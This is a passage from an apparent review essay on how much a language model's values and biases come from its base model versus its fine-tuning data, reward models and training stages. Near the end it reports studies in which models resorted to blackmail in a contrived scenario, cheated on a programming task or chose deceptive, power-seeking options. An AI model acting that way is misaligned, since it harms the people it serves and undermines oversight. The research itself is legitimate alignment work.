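| Grouped by dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Grouped at random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base did better than chance in both analyses, while grouping them by dataset did so only with the individual scenarios. When a clustering algorithm sorted the models into two groups from their scenario scores alone, it separated OLMo from T5 with two exceptions.

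The base therefore has a clearer effect than the dataset, but a score of 0.104 is low. Models with different bases were on average only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base, and the figure for datasets was 4%. Most of the difference between these models comes from neither the base nor the dataset.

Part of the reason is that on 12 of the 32 biases, including stereotyping and confirmation bias, all four combinations of base and dataset had average scores too close to zero to count as a bias. On others, the scores depended heavily on the seed. When the researchers trained OLMo on Tulu-2 with three seeds, its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. They also compared their models with the versions the original developers had released after training on the same data. Even after averaging over seeds, the two sets of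 bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers' lighter training method and the smaller Flan dataset may account for some of that difference.

Individual biases show more than the overall score. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Bias score | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
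| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The framing effect, in which a model's choice depends on how the options are worded, depends almost entirely on the base model. Changing the base shifts the score by more than 0.35, while changing the dataset shifts it by at most 0.05. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, shows the same pattern. For in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, the Tulu-2 dataset gives a lower score than Flan when the base is OLMo but a higher one when it is T5. This apparent interaction between dataset and base could be due to chance, because scores varied enough between random seeds to produce it.

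The difference in belief bias between OLMo and T5 appeared only after fine-tuning, with either dataset. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 on valid arguments, so neither base model showed a bias that SFT could have preserved. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency which fine-tuning brings out. A simpler possibility is that the base models couldn't handle the tests. They scored 28.6% and 23.0% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that answers more or less at random will show no bias. In either case, a developer who tested the base models for belief bias would not have predicted the difference. Belief bias is also a favourable example for the case that inclinations survive, because the researchers chose it after seeing OLMo and T5 move in opposite directions in their developers' own releases.

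OLMo and T5 have different architectures, and the researchers trained only weights added to them, which may limit how much SFT can change. They therefore also examined six models that other groups had trained in full, three from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B. Each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping by base again gave the higher silhouette score, 0.096 against 0.014 for grouping by dataset. Llama 2 and Mistral have similar architectures, so the pattern does not seem to require a large architectural difference. But the replication is weaker evidence than it first appears, because one team trained all three Mistral models and other teams trained the Llama ones, so grouping by base also groups the models by who trained them.

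### Honesty and kindness in eight trained models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how a model balances honesty against kindness, which is closer to what a developer would call character than cognitive biases are.

The experiment used stories that psychologists had written for a study of human politeness. In one of them, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The model is told how many stars out of five the speaker would really give the cake, and chooses a remark from a list of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake often say that it was "not amazing".

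To interpret the choices, the researchers fitted a formula from the same study, in which the appeal of a remark u is

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

The speaker is more likely to make remarks with a higher total. The three weights are what the researchers want to know:

- The informational weight, ω_inf, measures how much the speaker cares that the listener can work out the true rating.
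- The social weight, ω_soc, measures how much the speaker cares that the listener infers a good rating and feels pleased.
- The presentational weight, ω_pre, measures how much the speaker cares about appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

A fourth number, φ, describes that balance. At φ = 1 the speaker wants to appear purely informative, and at φ = 0 purely kind. φ was 0.49 for people the psychologists had asked to be informative and 0.37 for those asked to be kind.

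The researchers trained two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, DPO and PPO. UltraFeedback favours instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty, while HH-RLHF puts more emphasis on harmlessness. Each of the eight resulting models had one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and then one pass of preference optimization, during which the researchers measured the weights at intervals.

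As Murthy and colleagues expected, UltraFeedback gave both models a higher informational weight and a lower social weight than HH-RLHF did. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen ended with a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama. Most of the change took place in the first quarter of training, so a little more of the same training seems unlikely to have closed the gap.

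The exception was φ. Under DPO, Qwen's φ moved almost to 1 with both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced. Under PPO, φ ended at about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset.

The training settings may explain this. PPO ran with a KL coefficient of 0.001, a penalty so weak that the reward should override most differences between starting models. DPO used β = 0.1, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the rewards may be on different scales. Every PPO run also used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so the four PPO models shared more of their training than the four DPO models did. In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, a stronger penalty seems to have kept PPO from changing the models' stances much. How much PPO changes the base model's inclinations therefore probably depends heavily on how strong the developer makes the penalty.

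The agreement on φ may also be less certain than it looks. In the formula, φ affects a model's choice of remark only through the presentational weight, so when that weight is small, the model's answers contain little information about φ and the estimate is unreliable. The other weights did not converge under PPO, even though the penalty was just as weak for them.

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference dataset or the algorithm. Their design supports part of this. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so Qwen's preference for information may not come from pretraining. The researchers also seem to have trained each combination only once, and choosing among eight set phrases is a narrow test of honesty. However, all the models in a dataset group went through the same SFT stage, which the researchers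 think may have made the starting models more alike, and Qwen and Llama still differed.

### Traits that nobody trained

Those who think the training recipe determines character can reply that these recipes were never meant to change the traits in question. Nobody assembled Flan or Tulu-2 to make models less sensitive to framing, so the fact that this bias persists is weak evidence about how strong training is. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers could choose instruction data that avoid reinforcing biases, or reward unbiased answers. When Maiya and colleagues wrote a constitution for the character they wanted, their three models' trait rankings moved much closer together.

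This is a good reply to the cross-tuning study. A better test would train OLMo and T5 on examples that give the same answer under both framings, then check whether OLMo was still more sensitive to the framing than T5 in new scenarios. If it was, the base model's inclination would have survived training against it, which is a much stronger result than surviving training that didn't target it.

The reply is weaker against the politeness study. UltraFeedback is partly meant to teach truthfulness, and the datasets moved the informational and social weights in the expected directions. The training evidently affected the trait, yet Qwen and Llama still differed. A defender of the recipe can still say that few of the preference pairs concern bad cakes or anything similar, and that the datasets' developers never specified how to balance honesty against kindness. Both points are fair, but they apply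 to most of the preference data developers use.

Even if the reply is right, the base model still strongly influences every trait that the training does not address. No developer can write examples for every disposition a model might have, and few would think to include the framing effect. A developer who moves a recipe to a new base model can therefore expect the traits the recipe describes to carry over better than the ones it omits. The omitted traits include some that the developer liked in the old model and never had to train.

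Both sides have so far assumed that the two models train on the same reward. In the worked example, "Love" earned the same extra point whichever model gave the answer. But if a developer builds a new reward model from the new base, the reward may differ.

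## Reward models that inherit values from their base

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the layer that turns the network's internal signals into probabilities for the next word and put in one that turns them into a single number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) stands for the network's internal signals after it processes prompt x and answer y, and w and b are new weights. Training on preference pairs sets w and b and usually adjusts the rest of the network too. But h starts out as earlier training left it, so reward models with different bases start with different signals for judging an answer.

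Developers often build the reward model from the same model they will later train. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, the assistant and every reward model start from the same fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Using such a recipe on a new base also produces a new reward model, so the scores used to train the assistant can change even when the preference pairs and settings stay the same.

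A developer could avoid this by keeping the old reward model, but it may not work well with a new base. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports PPO runs that trained one assistant, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Those built from Tulu mostly worked well, while those built from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama worked much worse, even when they scored highly on the benchmark. This happened even though Tulu and Meta's model share the same pretrained base. The paper recommends copying a good reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. A new base may also split text into different tokens, which makes the old reward model awkward to connect.

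### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to see which values a reward model rewards. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Sorting the scores gives a complete ranking without sampling.

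Two of the ten public reward models tested this way gave the "Love" and "Freedom" answers mentioned earlier. The same developer trained both on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma 2 2B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B.

| Reward score | "Love" | "Freedom" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based | 4.28 | at most 3.86 |
| Llama-based | 2.67 | 3.27 |

"Wonder" and "hope" also ranked near the top for the Gemma-based model, and "opportunity" and "discovery" for the Llama-based one. The models differed even more in what they scored lowest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to broken fragments of code.

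Across all ten models, sharing a base explained 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings were. But when the researchers added each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, that position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the base only 0.05. The two are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-placed models all use Gemma 2 27B and the next six all use Llama, so the regression doesn't show which matters more.

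### Agency and communion

In the follow-up study, Christian and colleagues quantified these impressions using psychologists' dictionaries of words that express agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). They checked how highly the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, ranked these words.

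They used 54 prompts, up from three in the earlier study. Half were positive, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good") with three endings, such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word. The other half asked for the worst thing in the same ways. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so here they scored only nouns from the dictionaries.

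On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that the two groups overlap heavily, with a random score from the higher group exceeding one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

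The reversal is the most convincing part of the result. The 2025 work found that reward models tend to score common words higher, so a Gemma-based model might rank "love" highly just because the word is common. But then it should also rank "love" highly as an answer for the worst thing ever, and it ranks it low.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral foundations, gives less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on the positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the gap for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The gaps for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words themselves more than the values those words express.

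Communion words outnumber agency words among the highest-scoring tokens of both Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but by less in the Llama-based ones. On average, the top ten tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this leaning, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the makers' post-training can't be its only source.

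To compare more models, they needed a score for how much more one model favours a word than another does. The obvious choice is the difference between the two log probabilities, but this gives huge values for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average probability of the word:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. To test the score, researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "obedience", and the score identified all ten.

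For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the token "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second-lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The score can grow with model size even if the order of preference hasn't changed, because it gives more weight to likely words and so rises when a larger model gives the same favourite answer more consistently. The comparison across sizes also uses only two words and one prompt, which the researchers chose after noticing the difference. It does show that the contrast is not limited to two small models.

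### Training reward models on identical data

The ten public models differ in more than their bases. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, for example, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. The training minimised the standard loss for reward models:

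loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

One pair of models was trained on all of Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs. Others were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

On Skywork, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next 3,000 steps as each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its score for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "decision". The gap then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 5,600 steps, so more passes over the same pairs would probably not have closed it.

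Training on more data mitigated the gap between Llama and Gemma, but in these runs it took about 100,000 pairs or more. Which collection the data came from made little difference. The researchers also trained reward models from Qwen2.5-3B, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. On Skywork, Qwen's gap had not narrowed at all after training on 106,000 pairs. The 100,000 figure therefore describes one pair of bases and one pair of values, and developers can't rely on it for others.

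The two public reward models behind the "Love" and "Freedom" answers still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developer used an unusual training method that keeps the original next-word layer and penalises the reward model for losing its ability to generate text, which probably preserves more of the base model. These models are the best-known example of inherited values, but their training may have favoured inheritance, and an ordinary reward model trained on that much data might show much less.

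The loss helps explain why a gap can survive training. It depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and only for pairs in the dataset. Few of those pairs are likely to concern the greatest thing ever, so the scores on that topic depend on how the network generalises from other examples.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in the random seed, and built reward models from each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. So even bases with the same design and data can produce noticeably different rewards.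 Such random variation may also have affected the individual runs by Christian and colleagues, though it can't easily explain why ten public models and 21 pairs of language models show the same pattern.

### From word scores to a trained model's character

Christian and colleagues write that the bias appears in the behaviour of language models trained on these rewards, but they trained no such models. Their evidence for this is the reward models' own top-ten lists. A ranking of single words can affect an assistant's character only after several further steps.

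The leaning would have to show up in ordinary answers, which are often paragraphs long. The 2025 work used an optimisation method to find high-scoring sequences of several tokens, and these followed the same patterns as the single words. This is some evidence that the leaning extends to longer text, but such sequences are still very different from a page of advice.

The assistant must also produce answers that differ in the relevant way, because a reward can only steer it between answers that it gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of training depends on reward variance, the spread of the scores over the answers that a model currently tends to give. If V is the average variance over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). When V is close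 to zero, training hardly changes the model, however accurate the reward model is. An assistant that almost always answers "Love" would therefore learn very slowly from a reward model that prefers "Freedom".

There is good evidence that some of a reward model's leanings pass to the models trained with it. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only the final-layer weights of a reward model based on Mistral 7B, to make its scores depend less on features such as length and flattery. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with the original reward model and with the edited one. Training with the edited one led to less padding and less sycophancy, while a judge model rated the quality as about the same. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar effect from the size of the reward model. An assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score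 by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answers much steadier in length.

These examples concern features, such as length, that the reward model can score in almost every answer. Few answers involve a choice between freedom and love, so a leaning towards communion will rarely affect the reward if most training prompts ask for code or homework help. When Bhatia and colleagues ran PPO on the general-purpose UltraFeedback data, support for abortion, immigration and climate action rose by 5, 11 and 20 percentage points. If ordinary preference training moves values no further than this, a leaning in the reward can do only limited damage.

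An inherited leaning therefore probably affects the trained assistant to some extent, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could test this directly by training a Llama and a Gemma assistant with each of the two matched reward models, then comparing the values in the assistants' full-length answers. Christian and colleagues have published the reward models needed for this.

### Rebuilt, frozen or no reward model

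The earlier worked example, in which two models answer only "Love" or "Freedom", shows why it matters whether a developer rebuilds the reward model. Suppose model A is a Llama model and model B is a Gemma model. The starting probabilities are still invented, but the rewards now come from the public pair of reward models. The Llama-based reward model scores "Freedom" 0.59 points higher than "Love", while the Gemma-based one scores "Love" at least 0.42 points higher than "Freedom". The table uses 0.42. As before, a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

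| Probability of "Love" | A, β = 1 | B, β = 1 | A, β = 0.1 | B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Llama-based reward model for both | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-based reward model for both | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| Each with its own | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

With a strong penalty, the gap between A and B stays at about 40 points if they share a reward model and widens to 59 if they use separate ones. With a weak penalty, they reach almost the same answer if they share a reward model and opposite answers if they don't. Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the starting model but increases the influence of whatever the reward model inherited. Real gaps may be much smaller, because this pair of reward models is an extreme case and the scale of reward scores is partly arbitrary.

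A frozen reward model gives both assistants the same target, and that target reflects the reward model's own base. In the table, both assistants move towards "Freedom" or both towards "Love", depending on which reward model the developer kept. The PPO runs by Murthy and colleagues are a real example. They shared the reward model ArmoRM, one of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied. ArmoRM has a Llama 3 base, so even Qwen was trained on scores from a Llama-based model. That shared reward may be why φ, the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, came out similar in all four runs. Nobody has tested this by repeating the runs with a reward model built from Qwen.

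Using the same frozen reward model also doesn't guarantee that training will be equally effective for different base models. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the one that gave the best results depended on the starting model. Developers stop training long before it reaches the ideal end point, so one assistant may have learned most of what a reward model rewards while another has learned very little of it.

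DPO has no separate reward model to rebuild or freeze. Instead, the model being trained defines a reward through its own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) + β log Z(x)

At the start of DPO training, π equals π₀, so every answer to a prompt has the same implicit reward, with no preference inherited from the base. As the model learns from the preference pairs, its answers to other prompts also change, in ways that depend on the base. DPO therefore resembles training a new reward model for each base. If the data covered every relevant answer, both bases would learn the same reward, and the result would match that of a shared reward model.

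Real preference data don't cover most possible answers. A separate reward model also scores new answers during training, so its biases can affect prompts that the preference data never included. DPO trains only on the pairs in the data, so it could be less exposed to inherited values than training with a rebuilt reward model. In the politeness experiment, Qwen and Llama had different values of φ after DPO, but differences between the starting models could explain this even if the implicit reward were the same.

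## The case that it depends on the stage and coverage of training

The experiments described so far gave mixed results. In *Value Drifts*, Llama and Qwen both took on the neutral stance of their SFT data but responded differently to later DPO training. In the cross-tuning study, OLMo and T5 showed different biases that neither dataset addressed. A third view, meant to explain both results, is that a recipe changes every base model but makes two models alike only under certain conditions.

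SFT depends less on the starting model than DPO or reinforcement learning does, so a trait that SFT settles should match more closely across base models. Traits should also match more closely in situations like those covered by the training data. In other situations, each model has to generalise, and different base models may do so differently.

If this is right, two models trained on the same data should match on some questions and differ on others.

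### Covered and uncovered questions

An experiment by Liu and colleagues allows this comparison. It used multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave opposing answers. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). For each pair, the training data covered half of the questions, with 25 rewritten versions of each but never the original wording. The other half, the uncovered questions, did not appear in any form.

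The training answers mixed the two groups' opinions in eleven proportions, from all the second group's to all the first group's. The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The mixture varied only in the last stage, and any earlier stages used a balanced one.

An agreement score of 50% means that a model leans towards neither group. The eleven mixtures are symmetric around 50%, so a model that only followed its data should average about 50% across them. An average well above or below 50% suggests a leaning that did not come from the data.

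| Average agreement with the first group | Llama, covered | Qwen, covered | Llama, uncovered | Qwen, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50.3% | 51.8% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| College graduates | 51.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 49.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 42.9% |

Llama and Qwen are always within 3 points of each other on covered questions, but between 4 and 10 points apart on uncovered ones. The contrast is sharper after SFT alone on a balanced mixture. On covered questions, Llama then sided with evangelical Protestants 50% of the time and Qwen 48%, but on uncovered questions Llama did so 63% of the time and Qwen 36%.

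The training data still affected the uncovered answers, and by about the same amount in both models. Averaged over all mixtures and training sequences, Llama's score on the uncovered party questions was 18.8 points from neutral and Qwen's was 19.2. The two models were also almost equal on education and religion. The recipe seems to have moved both models equally far, but around different midpoints.

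These results call for caution because the uncovered religion set has only 52 questions. Four of the five training sequences also start from the same balanced SFT model, so one unusual run could skew most of the average. Liu and colleagues repeated their runs with other seeds only for the party questions, and reported the variation only for the covered ones.

The other problem is that the models may have learned something simpler than opinions. When the researchers reversed the answer options, more Democratic training data usually made a model's answers look less Democratic, apparently because the model had learned to prefer high or low option numbers. Before any of this training, all three base models chose the first option at least about 95% of the time. Some of the gap on questions the training didn't cover may therefore arise because the base models respond differently to numbered lists,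 which would be a real difference between them but not a difference in values.

### How the last stage changes the match

Coverage did not guarantee a match after every training stage. Liu and colleagues also measured amplification, or how far the agreement score overshoots the mixture. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. The table gives the average amplification on covered questions across the three pairs of groups. A model that always gives the more common answer would average 25 points, the highest possible.

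| Amplification, covered questions | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

The three base models are within 2 points of each other after SFT alone, and within 3 after SFT and DPO. When GRPO follows SFT directly, Qwen barely amplifies the mixture, while Llama and OLMo amplify it strongly. Qwen's amplification at a single mixture varied by about 7 points between seeds, but it was lower than Llama's and OLMo's for all three pairs of groups, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

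GRPO has the model generate several answers to each question (eight in this experiment), and the model learns only when their rewards differ. The reward favoured each group's answer as often as the mixture specified, and there was no KL penalty. A model that maximised the reward would therefore always give the answer favoured more often, whatever its base. All three models stopped well short of that, and Qwen fell much further short than the others. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that different starting models can learn from the same reward at different speeds.

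The close match after SFT is partly due to the scoring, because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer. Under this scoring, a model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, as in its data, would count as siding with Democrats every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every training sequence, and most for SFT.

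### Preferences left by an earlier stage

A developer who applies a recipe to a new base model also needs to know how each stage affects the model's existing inclinations. Liu and colleagues tested this by using SFT to make eleven versions of each base model, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then training them further. These inclinations came from SFT instead of pretraining, but the experiment shows how later stages affect existing ones.

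A second round of SFT removed the old preference from all eleven versions of all three models, making them neutral when the new mixture contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the versions' preferences little, and the most partisan ones became neutral only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other side.

The DPO loss explains this difference. Suppose one of two answers is the preferred one in a share p of the pairs. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward for that answer exceeds the reward for the other by log(p/(1 − p)), which gives

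new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With a balanced mixture, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the odds don't change. With β = 0.1, the value used here, a 60–40 mixture multiplies the old odds by about 58. In the ideal case, a model that gives the Republican answer 99% of the time would need about 61% Democratic pairs to become neutral. With SFT, the ideal new odds are p/(1 − p), whatever the old odds were.

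Using DPO and GRPO together preserved even more of the old preference, and the effect again depended on the base model. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions did not become neutral at any mixture. With GRPO followed by DPO, the numbers were three, seven and none, so a developer could not have predicted OLMo's results from Llama's.

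An early stage can also affect a model in ways its final answers don't show. The researchers told trained Llama models to ignore the question and output the other group's answer. Models that had been neutral after their initial SFT switched 33% of the time, compared with 5–7% for models that SFT had given a clear preference, even if later training had changed that preference. Qwen switched more often than Llama, 13% of the time on average compared with 4%, when the prompt merely mentioned the opposing answer or attributed it to other people.

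### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning alone

These experiments used small models and narrow data. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined how much SFT contributes in commercial models. The team applied only SFT, with Gemini's usual data, to the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It then compared the results with the production versions, which also go through stages such as reinforcement learning.

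The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the production models across tests of safety-relevant behaviour. In one test, the models faced ethical dilemmas, and a judge model recorded wrong decisions and signs that the models recognised they were being tested. Others measured refusals of harmless prompts, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task to speed up an algorithm. The team also compared the models' behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

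The team had not expected this, and it warns that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The result fits the view that SFT settles much of a model's character, but the experiment compares each Gemini model only with a more fully trained version of itself, so it can't show whether a different base model would have acquired the same properties from the same data. It also doesn't separate the contribution of SFT from that of pretraining, because both versions share the same pretraining.

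Despite this result, reinforcement learning may still have a substantial influence on character. SFT data often contain a teacher model's answers, and a model trained on them can pick up habits that the teacher may have acquired through reinforcement learning.

### Traits that survive data filtering

In a follow-up, the Google DeepMind team reported that deleting the SFT examples that show a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it, though a developer might expect it to work if SFT settles the trait. The team studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

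To find the source of these traits, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3. They kept the prompts fixed and varied which model wrote the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set, and another came from the original Olmo data, which two other models had written.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini wrote the answers, but not when the other models wrote them. Since the base model was the same throughout, its pretraining cannot have made these two traits inevitable. Training a new base model on Gemini's SFT data might give it the same traits, though the experiment didn't test that.

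The team then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and the Olmo answers to the rest produced date confusion, and the reverse prevented it. But deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

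Deleting the examples did not make the model behave as its base would have. The model apparently learned the same behaviour from the remaining Gemini answers, so it needed examples of different behaviour to lose it. A model's behaviour in situations that the data don't cover can therefore depend on the rest of the data as well as on its base.

Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect across model families. They had politically or socially slanted Llama models answer common-sense, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained small student models on the answers. The students shifted slightly towards their teachers' views, although the data contained no opinion questions. On covered questions, students of opposing teachers differed by an average of 3.6 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 5.6 for OLMo. The teachers differed by 62.8 points.

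Negative emotion followed a different pattern from the other two Gemini traits, falling when the prompts changed but varying little with the choice of teacher. In the study's only comparison of base models, Olmo trained on Olmo data expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini trained on Olmo data. The difference may come from pretraining, although Gemini received only a sample of the prompts while Olmo seems to have received the full mixture.

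### Identical post-training after different pretraining

To isolate the effect of pretraining, some researchers have built base models that differ only in selected training text and then given them identical post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. In one model's synthetic documents the systems acted as their developers would want, and in the other's they deceived people, sought power or otherwise misbehaved.

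The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They generated some scenarios from articles and similar material, and wrote synthetic documents about matching situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
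|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned option in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. A large amount of ordinary post-training had therefore left a gap of 25 percentage points between two models of the same design.

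The coverage of the post-training data may explain this result. The data included 150,000 safety examples for SFT and 26,000 for DPO, but these mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help. Tice and colleagues point out that the test scenarios instead concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself. The experiment therefore shows that a base model's inclinations can survive post-training that mostly doesn't address them. Post-training with many examples of an AI accepting shutdown, for instance, might have closed the gap between the models.

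The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but ended up less misaligned than the model with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, a developer can't assume that base models will keep the same ranking after post-training. But each model came from a single pretraining run, so chance may have contributed to the result.

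Whether the effect lasts also depends on the kind of later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same kind of documents in midtraining, a late phase of pretraining that usually adds higher-quality text. Documents about misaligned AI made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the model had trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues used neither reasoning post-training nor realistic agent tests, so the two results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's results make it doubtful that the 25-point gap would appear in a modern assistant.

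### The same cheese preferences for different reasons

Another experiment, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, clearly shows the role of coverage. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed the principles the models were supposed to follow. In a toy example, one model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both were then fine-tuned identically on conversations that expressed those preferences.

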